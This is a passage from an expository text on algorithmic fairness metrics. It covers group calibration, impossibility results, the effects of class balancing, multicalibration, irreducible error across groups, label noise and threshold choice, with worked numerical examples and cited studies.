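Suppose a tenth of the people fall in a bin with an average score of 0.75, but only 60% of them are positive. That bin adds 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the expected calibration error (ECE). For a calibration counterpart to worst-group accuracy, an evaluator can calculate ECE separately for each group and report the highest value, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calls MaxECE.

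Calibration error measured with bins depends on the choice of bins, as Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCGrad*. Chance also inflates the measured error in small groups. If ten people all have a correct score of 0.5, the share who are positive will differ from 0.5 by about 12 percentage points on average. For 1,000 people, the average difference is 1.3 points.

### Accuracy and scores

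Two models can make identical decisions from different scores. Suppose both flag the same 500 people in a group of 1,000, and 90% of the people flagged are positive, compared with 10% of the rest. One model gives the flagged people a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, while the other gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Both models are 90% accurate at a threshold of 0.5. If their decisions also match in every other group, they have the same worst-group accuracy, accuracy gap, equalised odds gap and precision.

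However, the 0.9/0.1 model has an ECE of zero in this group and the 0.55/0.45 model has an ECE of 0.35. A hospital that operates only when the risk exceeds 70% would operate on 500 people if it used the 0.9/0.1 model and on nobody if it used the other.

Conversely, calibration does not guarantee equal accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, a calibrated model is right about a share s of the people with a score s above the threshold, because it predicts that they are positive. Below the threshold it predicts that they are negative and is right about a share 1 − s. Therefore

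accuracy in a group = the average of max(s, 1 − s) over its members.

Two groups can have calibrated scores and the same base rate but different accuracy. If half of group 1 score 0.9 and half score 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 gives 90% accuracy. If half of group 2 score 0.6 and half score 0.4, the same threshold gives 60%. Both base rates are 50%, but the accuracy gap is 30 points. A developer could close the gap by moving a random 37.5% of the people in each of group 1's score bins to the other bin and relabelling the bins 0.6 and 0.4. The scores would still be calibrated, but this would be levelling down, because group 1's accuracy would fall to 60% and group 2's would not improve.

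Calibrated scores can also produce unequal precision, because precision is then the average score of the people above the threshold. An example from Garg and colleagues, with the lowest score adjusted as they suggest so that every score is calibrated, has 100 people in each group:

| Score | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 people, 16 positive | 40 people, 16 positive |
| 0.50 | 20 people, 10 positive | 40 people, 20 positive |
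| 0.75 | 40 people, 30 positive | 20 people, 15 positive |

At a threshold of 0.49, the model flags 60 people in each group. Precision is 66.7% in the orange group and 58.3% in the blue group, and accuracy is 64% and 59% respectively. Raising the threshold to 0.55 makes precision 75% in both groups but does not change either group's accuracy.

### Chouldechova's identity

Precision, the base rate and the two error rates are linked by arithmetic. In a group of n people with base rate p, the number of true positives is n × p × (1 − false negative rate). By the definition of precision, the number of false positives is the number of true positives multiplied by (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing by the n × (1 − p) actual negatives gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

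false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate).

The screening example satisfies it:

- Group A: 1 × (0.25 / 0.75) × 0.9 = 30%
- Group B: (1 / 9) × (0.794 / 0.206) × 0.35 = 15%

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates are proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is each group's base rate. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do, unless precision is 100%. This is why COMPAS could have similar precision for Black and white defendants but very different error rates.

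The table compares the original screening model with two others applied to the same people. One satisfies equalised odds, and the other has a precision of 75% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups.

| Group A / group B | Original model | Equalised odds | Equal precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% / 15% | 40% / 40% | 26.7% / 3.0% |
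| Precision | 75% / 20.6% | 66.7% / 18.2% | 75% / 75% |
| **Accuracy** | **80% / 80%** | **70% / 62%** | **76.7% / 95.3%** |

The model with equal precision and recall has the largest accuracy gap of the three, at 18.7 points. Its error rate in each group is

p × [false negative rate + true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision],

and the bracket is the same for both groups. Sickness is five times as common in group A, so the error rate there is five times as high.

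Equal precision can make equal accuracy impossible. If precision is 75% in both groups, a model that detects all 500 sick people in group A also raises about 167 false alarms, so its accuracy there cannot exceed 83.3%. In group B, accuracy starts at 90% when the model flags almost nobody and rises as it flags more people, because three in four flags are correct, so it stays above group A's accuracy whatever the detection rates.

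### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar conflict for scores. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class, meaning that actual positives have the same average score in both groups
- balance for the negative class, meaning that actual negatives have the same average score in both groups

The two balance conditions extend equalised odds from decisions to scores. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

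The proof is short. Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

The equation (1 − p) × x + p × y = p rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p / (1 − p) differs, so the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the screening example, calibrated scores that average 0.7 for sick people must average 0.3 for healthy people in group A and 0.033 in group B.

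Equal base rates make the combination possible but do not ensure it. A model that gives everyone the base rate as a score always achieves it, but cannot tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgements as well as algorithms, since it does not depend on where the scores come from.

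Accuracy, which is not one of the three conditions, can be equal across groups when a model is calibrated and base rates differ. Suppose a calibrated model gives only scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Its accuracy and precision are both 80% in any group. If half of one group and a tenth of another score 0.8, the base rates are 50% and 26%. The model then detects 80% of positives in the first group and 31% in the second. An audit of accuracy, calibration and precision would find no difference between these groups.

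### How balancing the training data distorts scores

Developers often make positives and negatives equally common in training so that training gives enough weight to the rarer class, but this changes the model's scores. The odds that a case is positive are the odds in the population multiplied by the strength of the evidence in that case. Raising the base rate from 10% to 50% raises the population odds from 1/9 to 1, so a model that exactly fits the balanced data multiplies everyone's odds by nine. A person with a true risk of 25% has odds of 1/3, which the model raises to 3, giving a score of 75%.

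A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced model's scores therefore selects the same people as a threshold of 0.1 on correct scores. In practice too, balancing may do little more than move the threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular balancing method, cites work on logistic regression by Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in which balancing led to large overestimates of risk for the rarer class and did not rank cases any better. Balancing improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold did. The review also describes a 2024 study of 1,566 models built on health records, in which balancing generally led models to overestimate risk without improving the ranking.

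If the only change is in the proportions of the classes, a formula reverses the distortion:

corrected score = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × q),

where r is the true base rate divided by the training base rate, and q is the same ratio for negatives. For a score of 0.75, r is 0.2 and q is 1.8, and the corrected score is 0.25.

The formula fails when balancing also changes what the positives look like, as SMOTE does by interpolating between real positives to create artificial ones. When Liu applied the formula to gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five datasets, average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to outcomes in held-out data, cut it to 0.026. The formula failed partly because it can only undo the effect of balancing, and these trees had an ECE of 0.082 even without SMOTE.

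Discarding negatives harmed calibration more than SMOTE did in Liu's tests. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, it raised average ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 cases, because training on another balanced sample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that sample had the same distorted base rate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of the base rate.

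Recalibrating on held-out data is a common remedy, but its success varies. It brought ECE below that of the untreated model on all five of Liu's datasets, but in simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) it did not always correct the miscalibration. Platt scaling is a recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) found that it may be suitable after some negatives are discarded if it would also have calibrated a model trained on the full data.

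Balancing attribute-label groups, as group reweighting does, also changes the base rate of each attribute group by a different amount. In the screening data, it leaves group A's base rate at 50% but raises group B's from 10% to 50%. If the model can tell the groups apart, a score of 0.75 then corresponds to a 75% risk in group A and a 25% risk in group B. Correcting the scores requires a separate adjustment for each group.

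### Calibration by group after robust training

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured calibration by group for three training methods. The model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups are comments that mention a particular identity. These are the ECE values for some of the groups:

| Identity mentioned (test comments) | Standard training | Group reweighting | Group DRO |
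|---|---|---|---|
| None (18,217) | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Female (566) | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| White (276) | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Black (146) | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Jewish (83) | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| **Highest of all groups reported** | **0.144** | **0.257** | **0.145** |

Group DRO nearly equalised expected calibration error across groups, but it did so by worsening calibration for comments with no identity and for seven of the eight identity groups, while the highest error stayed the same. It did not equalise accuracy. The error rate for comments mentioning white people was 19.9 points higher than for comments with no identity under standard training, and 20.5 points higher under group DRO.

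Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments mentioning white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. A website that automatically removed comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore delete about one in ten of these harmless comments.

The small groups weaken the evidence about standard training, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have a higher ECE on 83 comments than on 18,217. Part of that disparity is therefore noise, but the rise from 0.087 to 0.257 for comments mentioning white people is probably too large to be noise alone. An image-classification replication, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), also found that group DRO lowered confidence scores as it raised accuracy for minority groups.

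Calibrating each group separately does not bring their error rates together. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, applied Platt scaling to each group. Expected calibration error fell in 33 of 48 runs, but the equalised odds gap rose by 0.009 on average, a change too small to distinguish from zero. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared training methods and found that precision can also conflict with worst-group accuracy.

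### Multicalibration

Multicalibration extends calibration within groups to a large collection of overlapping subgroups, so it addresses the same concern as work on fairness gerrymandering. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it and proved that it can be achieved for any collection of sufficiently large subgroups. The resulting model only needs to be slightly more complex than the rules that describe the subgroups.

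The original multicalibration algorithm looks for a subgroup and score range where the average score is wrong, corrects the scores there, and repeats. Suppose older women with scores near 0.4 have an average score of 0.4, but 60% of them are positive. Adding 0.2 to their scores reduces their mean squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. Every such correction also reduces the error for the whole population, so multicalibration need not make predictions worse on average, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Requiring equal performance involves a larger tradeoff because, according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025), a model cannot be equally useful for arbitrary subgroups without losing calibration.

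Tests of multicalibration methods have had mixed results. Tax and colleagues, mostly at Meta, developed MCGrad, which fits decision trees to the errors of an existing model. The trees use the model's current score as an input, so they can find errors that occur only in certain subgroups at certain scores. MCGrad repeats this step until performance on held-out data stops improving.

On 11 datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a very large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, isotonic regression by 16%, the original algorithm by 36%, and a rival method that had access to the list by 51%. In a trial on 120 of Meta's production models, MCGrad improved ECE for 86%.

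Some measures of multicalibration compare each group's error with the error expected by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that measures without this comparison mostly reflect noise, and that isotonic regression performs well against specialised methods. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark results in which ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a specialised method. The advantage of specialised methods therefore depends on the data and on which groups the evaluator checks.

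### When calibration matters more than accuracy

Calibration matters most when people act on the score itself. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will succeed. Even if the model classifies patients correctly, a score that is too low can cause distress, and one that is too high can give false hope. The paper also examined the three best models from a skin cancer competition and found that they often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new data. Comparing AUC between groups would not reveal such errors. For example, halving every score in one group leaves the ranking within that group, and therefore its AUC, unchanged.

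A correct score also lets different users set different thresholds. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic should act when the risk exceeds 10%. If balancing has multiplied the predicted odds by nine, the same 10% threshold selects everyone whose true risk exceeds about 1.2%.

Systems that pass uncertain cases to people also depend on scores. In Surana's toxicity study, setting aside the least confident 30% of a standard model's predictions reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more however many cases Surana set aside, because the model made many of its mistakes with high confidence. When a system acts automatically at a fixed threshold and nobody sees the score, calibration matters less than the error rates.

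Calibration does not ensure that a score is informative for every group. If the clinic gave everyone in group B a score of 0.1, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 the clinic would detect none of the 100 sick people. Multicalibration would rule out these scores if a large enough subgroup at higher risk, such as people with a particular symptom, could be identified from the data.

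Even informative, calibrated scores can harm one group more than another. Chouldechova considered a sentencing policy that gives a longer penalty to anyone above a threshold. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the model with equal precision and recall, those rates are 26.7% and 3.0%, so with an extra penalty of 12 months, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate would serve 2.8 months more on average.

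Calibration can also preserve a shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, and in the training data drains appeared in 75% of images of collapsed lungs and 25% of the other images. A model calibrated within each group learns a higher base rate for images with drains, so it underestimates the risk for untreated patients. The standard network's AUC was 0.995 when drains matched the diagnosis, but 0.23 when separating sick patients without drains from healthy patients with them.

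Kina and Petersen recalibrated the scores as if both groups had the same base rate, which brought both figures to 0.73. The test set had only 100 images, so 0.73 is imprecise, but the improvement from 0.23 is far larger than the likely error. The method requires the hospital to record whether each patient has a drain, and it is appropriate only when the difference in base rates is specific to the training data. In the screening example, where group B really is at lower risk, adjusting both groups to a base rate of 50% would give a score of 0.75 to people in group B whose true risk is 25%.

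## Why the best possible model can have unequal accuracy

A model can be as accurate as its data allow for every group and still be more accurate for one group than for another. Suppose the same rule links features to outcomes for everyone. Given the features, the likelier outcome has a probability of 90% in clear cases and 60% in ambiguous ones. The best classifier always predicts the likelier outcome, so in both groups it correctly predicts 90% of clear cases and 60% of ambiguous ones.

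| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clear cases | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy, clear cases | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy, ambiguous cases | 60% | 60% |
| **Accuracy** | **84%** | **72%** |

The accuracy gap is 12 points, although the classifier treats identical cases identically. No other classifier using these features could do better for either group, so closing the gap would require worse predictions for group A. If A had B's mix of cases, the classifier's accuracy on A would also be 72%.

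Statisticians call such a classifier Bayes-optimal and refer to its remaining error as noise, or irreducible error. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance, the last two of which better modelling can reduce. Bias is error from a model too simple to represent the best rule. Variance is error from chance differences between training samples, and it tends to be larger for small groups. They proved that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected error across them without new information or added bias or variance.

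In medicine, noise can differ between groups for physical reasons. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast tissue, which can obscure a frontal chest X-ray. Hormone levels fluctuate more in women and affect many diagnoses, so a model without hormone measurements may have a harder task for women than for men.

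### What an optimal model guarantees

Even an optimal model can perform differently across groups, though auditors often treat any such difference as evidence of unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined when this happens in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They first assumed correct labels and representative data, then considered four ways in which groups can differ.

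Two apply when the features cause the outcome, as risk factors cause heart disease:

- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different mixes of features, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome. The clear-and-ambiguous example is of this kind.
- **Outcome shift:** the groups have the same mix of features, but the same features imply different risks because of some unrecorded factor.

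The other two apply when the outcome causes the features, as a disease changes an X-ray:

- **Label shift:** base rates differ, but sick people look alike in every group, and so do healthy people.
- **Presentation shift:** base rates are equal, but the disease looks different from one group to another.

The table gives the results for the best model that does not use group membership. Sufficiency means that groups have equal risk at equal scores, and separation is equalised odds applied to scores.

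| Setting | Criterion guaranteed | Comparison that removes the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Sufficiency | People with the same features, or the same score |
| Outcome shift | Neither | None of those considered |
| Label shift | Separation | People with the same true label |
| Presentation shift | Neither | None of those considered |

If the model also uses group membership, the best version satisfies sufficiency in all four settings, but none of the settings guarantees separation. Comparing people with the same score then always removes the accuracy gap. The same holds when several kinds of shift occur together.

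An optimal model is not guaranteed to be equally accurate for two groups in any setting, although it can be by coincidence. The 80/60 screening model is a case of label shift, and its 8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

### Comparing groups on the same mix of cases

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to check whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a gap. The evaluator first chooses a control variable, which can be the features, the true label or the score. To evaluate group B, they then weight everyone in the test population by the probability that a person with the same value of that variable belongs to B. This gives the whole population B's mix of cases. The test statistic is

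T_B = accuracy in group B − weighted accuracy in the whole population.

Suppose the groups in the opening example have 1,000 members each. Of the 1,200 clear cases, 400 belong to B, so every clear case gets a weight of 1/3. Of the 800 ambiguous cases, 600 belong to B, so every ambiguous case gets a weight of 3/4. The weighted population is 40% clear and 60% ambiguous, like group B, and the model's accuracy on it is 72%. T_B is therefore zero, and the mix of cases explains the whole gap.

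Now suppose the classifier is right about only 80% of B's clear cases. B's accuracy falls to 68%, while the weighted accuracy of the population is 70.7%. T_B is −2.7 points, so the model does worse for B than B's mix of cases can explain. The weights are probabilities, so they cannot exceed one, whereas methods that divide by a probability can give a few unusual people very large weights.

T_B can be zero even when the model is poor. If the classifier guessed at random in ambiguous cases, its accuracy would be 82% for A and 66% for B. T_B would still be zero because the classifier would guess equally badly for both groups, but the guessing would lower accuracy by six points for B and only two for A.

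Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two groups, one feature and 70,000 cases per setting, and the results broadly matched it. They compared decision-tree models trained with and without group membership. Including group membership improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the feature alone revealed the group. Controlling for the feature removed the groups' differences in log loss, a penalty on predicted probabilities, only in those two cases. In the other settings, models trained without group membership were miscalibrated for individual groups.

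They then used California census survey data, divided by race and ethnicity, to predict whether about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year and whether about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. For income, group membership improved predictions only slightly, and differences in features explained more of the performance gaps. For insurance, group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in features generally did not explain the gaps. The features were therefore missing something that is relevant to insurance and differs between the groups, though it cannot be identified from the data.

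Results for chest X-rays were similarly mixed. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) resampled test sets so that racial groups had equal sizes and similar ages and disease rates. On the CheXpert dataset, the model wrongly gave a "no finding" result to 23% of Black patients who had a finding, compared with 20% of white and Asian patients. After resampling, the rate was 20% for all three groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the model originally detected 71% of cases in Black patients, 77% in white patients and 78% in Asian patients. After resampling, these figures were 72%, 78% and 80%, so age and prevalence do not explain that disparity.

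### Label errors

A difference in measured accuracy can also come from mistakes in the test labels. Suppose a model is right about a share a of a group, and a share e of the group's labels are wrong at random. The model appears right when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong, so for a binary label

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e.

If a model is 90% accurate for two groups but 10% of one group's labels are wrong, its measured accuracy for that group is 82%. Even a perfect model would appear only 90% accurate for that group. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray datasets that found the most label noise among the oldest patients, so an audit by age could make a model look less accurate for those patients than it is.

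Systematic label errors can have the opposite effect. A model trained on them learns to repeat them, and the repeated mistakes count as correct on a test set with the same errors. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives an example in which training on noisy labels makes a classifier wrongly appear fair. In practice, the error may lie in the choice of label. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial system that used past healthcare costs to represent healthcare needs. This choice ignored racial differences in access to care.

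Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how far unrecorded reoffending could change the COMPAS results. For illustration, they assumed that only white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, and that enough had done so to make reoffending equally common in both groups. Under most assumptions about which white defendants these were, the differences in error rates were larger than those ProPublica measured.

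Under the same assumption, the data are not enough to tell which group COMPAS predicts more accurately. The hidden reoffenders would be 12% of white defendants. If COMPAS had flagged all of them, its accuracy for white defendants would rise from 67% to 79%, and if it had flagged none, accuracy would fall to 55%. Accuracy for Black defendants is 64%, which is within that range.

### Selection bias

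A test set can also miss a model's errors if it leaves out the people the model gets wrong. Suppose members of group B go to hospital only when their illness is advanced, so the hospital's data contain only clear cases from B. On this test set, the best classifier is 90% accurate for B and 84% accurate for A. B appears to be better served, but the classifier's accuracy for B in the whole population is 72%.

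In this example, the hospital's data distort the audit, but the classifier's predictions remain the best available for each patient. If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, the model itself can be wrong. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of negatives from each group, but only 50% of positives from one group and 25% from the other. A person with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that learned these apparent risks would look calibrated in a test set collected the same way, even though it underestimated risk in both groups, especially the second. Weighted evaluation cannot reveal this either, unless the evaluator knows how people were selected for the data.

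Data that merely contain the groups in the wrong proportions cause a different problem. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers a minority that makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the population the model will serve. Standard training gives this group too little weight, so part of its error may be avoidable. A fairness method that happens to increase the group's weight can then appear to improve accuracy without a trade-off. Asiaee and Aryan recommend comparing fairness methods with a reweighted standard model. The best weight for the minority is between 10% and 30%, because relying heavily on a small sample makes the model less stable.

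### A ceiling on the minimum

When one group has much more irreducible error than the others, that group can determine worst-group accuracy regardless of the training method. In the opening example, no method can raise worst-group accuracy above 72%.

The ceiling affects choices even between models that fall short of it:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group A (best possible 84%) | 74% | 83% |
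| Accuracy, group B (best possible 72%) | 71% | 70% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | **71%** | 70% |
| **Accuracy gap** | **3 points** | 13 points |
| Largest shortfall from the best possible | 10 points | **2 points** |

Model 1 does better on both worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap, although its accuracy is nine points lower for group A and only one point higher for group B. Group DRO also tends to favor models like this, because it gives more weight to the group with the highest loss even when accuracy for that group can't improve much.

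### Regret-based measures

The last row of the table is a measure of regret, which compares a model with the best one available for each group:

regret in group g = loss of the model in g − lowest achievable loss in g.

In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss. In their example, a single number must estimate the values in two groups. Every value in the first group is 0.1, and each value in the second is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

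| Estimate | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects an estimate of 0.6, which lowers the second group's loss by 0.03 and raises the first group's by 0.21. Randomness in the second group adds 0.25 to its loss whatever the estimate, so that group determines which estimate is selected. Using regret instead of loss removes most of that constant and selects 0.3.

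Minimising regret can also select the worse model, as Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge with a second example. Restated in terms of accuracy, the example has three models that score 100/0, 50/10 and 49/60 for two groups. The best available accuracies are 100% and 60%, so the models' largest regrets are 60, 50 and 51 points. Minimising regret selects the 50/10 model, which gains one point for the first group over the 49/60 model and loses 50 for the second. Worst-group accuracy selects the 49/60 model. Regret favours the 50/10 model because it measures the first group's loss against the 100/0 model's 100% accuracy, which no model acceptable to the second group can approach.

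An experiment on the CelebA photographs suggests that regret-based methods help mainly when some groups have noisier data than others. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) tested a new method of this kind. On the original data, it reduced the largest group regret slightly less than group DRO did. When one group had extra noise, it did better than group DRO and about as well as Agarwal and Zhang's method, which took roughly twice as long.

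The main difficulty is finding the lowest achievable loss. Agarwal and Zhang use the best model within a chosen class, while *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) subtracts the loss of the Bayes-optimal model. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), Zhang, Bai and colleagues estimate each group's minimum during training and show that they can control the resulting error. But that minimum still depends on the models considered. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the Bayes-optimal classifier is usually unavailable, so researchers often cannot measure noise directly. If every available model performs poorly for a group, regret measured against the best of them will be misleadingly small.

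### The case for looking at raw accuracy

People in the worse-served group bear the errors whatever causes them. In the opening example, the model is wrong about 28% of group B and 16% of group A, and knowing that a case was ambiguous doesn't help a misdiagnosed patient. Controlling for features can also hide part of the injustice because, as Pfohl and colleagues note, differences in health between racial and ethnic groups partly reflect social and structural conditions. A controlled comparison helps locate the cause of a gap, but it cannot replace the uncontrolled accuracies as a measure of how well the model serves each group.

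Irreducible error also depends on which features the model can use. If another medical test made half of group B's ambiguous cases clear, the best possible accuracy for B would rise from 72% to 81%.

In a study of credit scoring, *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit files, property records and demographic data for a sample drawn from 50 million US consumers. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse, measured by AUC, at predicting default among minority or low-income mortgage applicants than among others. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight narrowed the difference much. About half of the difference came from the contents of the credit files, such as short histories and few past loans.

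Most of the gap may be irreducible for a model restricted to those files, but Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally informative would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been rejected even though lending to them made economic sense. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because people who cannot borrow do not build the credit history that would make their risk easier to predict.

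More data of the same kind can help too. Chen and colleagues predicted income from census data and found that the difference in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. They projected that a difference of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. On a task of predicting book ratings from reviews, they estimated that collecting more data on authors from the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

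What looks like a difference in noise between groups can also turn out to be a fault in the model. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue may be why some chest X-ray models did worse for women even when trained only on women. But shortcuts explained a similar difference in the chest X-ray model that Alloula and colleagues describe. Better labels may also reduce such differences. In a skin disease study that Petersen and colleagues cite, further training on cases confirmed by biopsy greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours.

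Changing the algorithm may achieve less. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) estimated the best accuracy that a model with perfect knowledge of the data distribution could reach under various fairness constraints. The leading fairness methods already came close to that limit on standard tabular datasets, but had much more room for improvement when the data had missing values.

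## How thresholds and model selection move worst-group accuracy

The available features limit how high worst-group accuracy can go. How close a model gets to that limit depends partly on the decision threshold and on how the developer chooses among the models that training produces. Either choice can change worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points without changing the learned features.

### One set of scores, two thresholds

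Suppose a model has scored 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The table compares two thresholds on the same scores.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 85 |
| False negatives | 40 | 15 |
| False positives | 18 | 108 |
| True negatives | 882 | 792 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 85% |
| True negative rate | 98% | 88% |
| **Lower of the two rates** | **60%** | **85%** |
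| Precision | 76.9% | 44.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 87.7% |

The cases can also be split evenly between two attribute groups with the same base rate and the same true positive and true negative rates. Lowering the threshold then raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 85% over attribute-label groups, but lowers it from 94.2% to 87.7% over groups defined by the attribute alone. The equalised odds gap is zero at both thresholds, so neither change reflects a difference in how the model treats the two attribute groups.

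Lowering a threshold raises the true positive rate and reduces the true negative rate, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. That point stays the same when positives are rarer, but lowering the threshold to reach it adds more false alarms for each extra positive found. In the example, the lower threshold finds 25 more positives and adds 90 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were positive, the same change in rates would still raise worst-group accuracy by 25 points, but it would add about 40 false alarms for each extra positive found.

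Models trained in the standard way usually use a threshold of 0.5, which works well for average accuracy when the scores are calibrated. When positives are rare, many of them score below 0.5, so the true positive rate is low even if the model ranks cases well.

### Rescaling the scores of a finished model

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, tested whether large networks that did badly on rare groups had failed to learn useful features. They found that the features separated the groups reasonably well. Two corrections applied after training were competitive with changing the training itself. One kept the features fixed and retrained only the final layer, for example after discarding some examples from the common groups. The other gave each attribute group its own threshold, which requires knowing or estimating the attribute when the model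 is in use.

In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiply the model's score for each class by a class-specific factor that is the same for everyone, then predict the class with the largest product. With two classes and probabilities as scores, multiplying the positive score by s moves the threshold from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + s), so a factor of nine moves it to 0.1. They try many factors on a validation set with group labels, keep those that give the highest worst-group accuracy, and apply them to the test set. This takes seconds and needs no further training.

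A second version sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's internal features and finds separate factors for each cluster. Each test image then gets the factors of its nearest cluster. The table gives results on CelebA, where blond men are the rare group.

| Training method | Average accuracy, unscaled | Worst-group accuracy, unscaled | Scaled by class | Scaled by class and cluster |
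|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.5% | 34.5% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Class reweighting | 94.2% | 70.6% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| LfF | 92.4% | 55.6% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| JTT | 89.8% | 75.1% | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| Group reweighting | 92.9% | 88.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.2% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a standard model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. LfF (Learning from Failure) trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second one that focuses on the examples that are hard for the first. Both beat standard training by more than 20 points before scaling, but neither has a clear advantage after scaling. Class reweighting also gives results on the trade-off curve that scaling produces for the standard model, so it is mostly equivalent to choosing another operating point on that curve.

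Scaling both models by class shrinks Group DRO's lead over standard training in worst-group accuracy from 54 points to about 7. Scaling the standard model alone makes up about nine tenths of the original difference, but lowers its average accuracy to about 92%.

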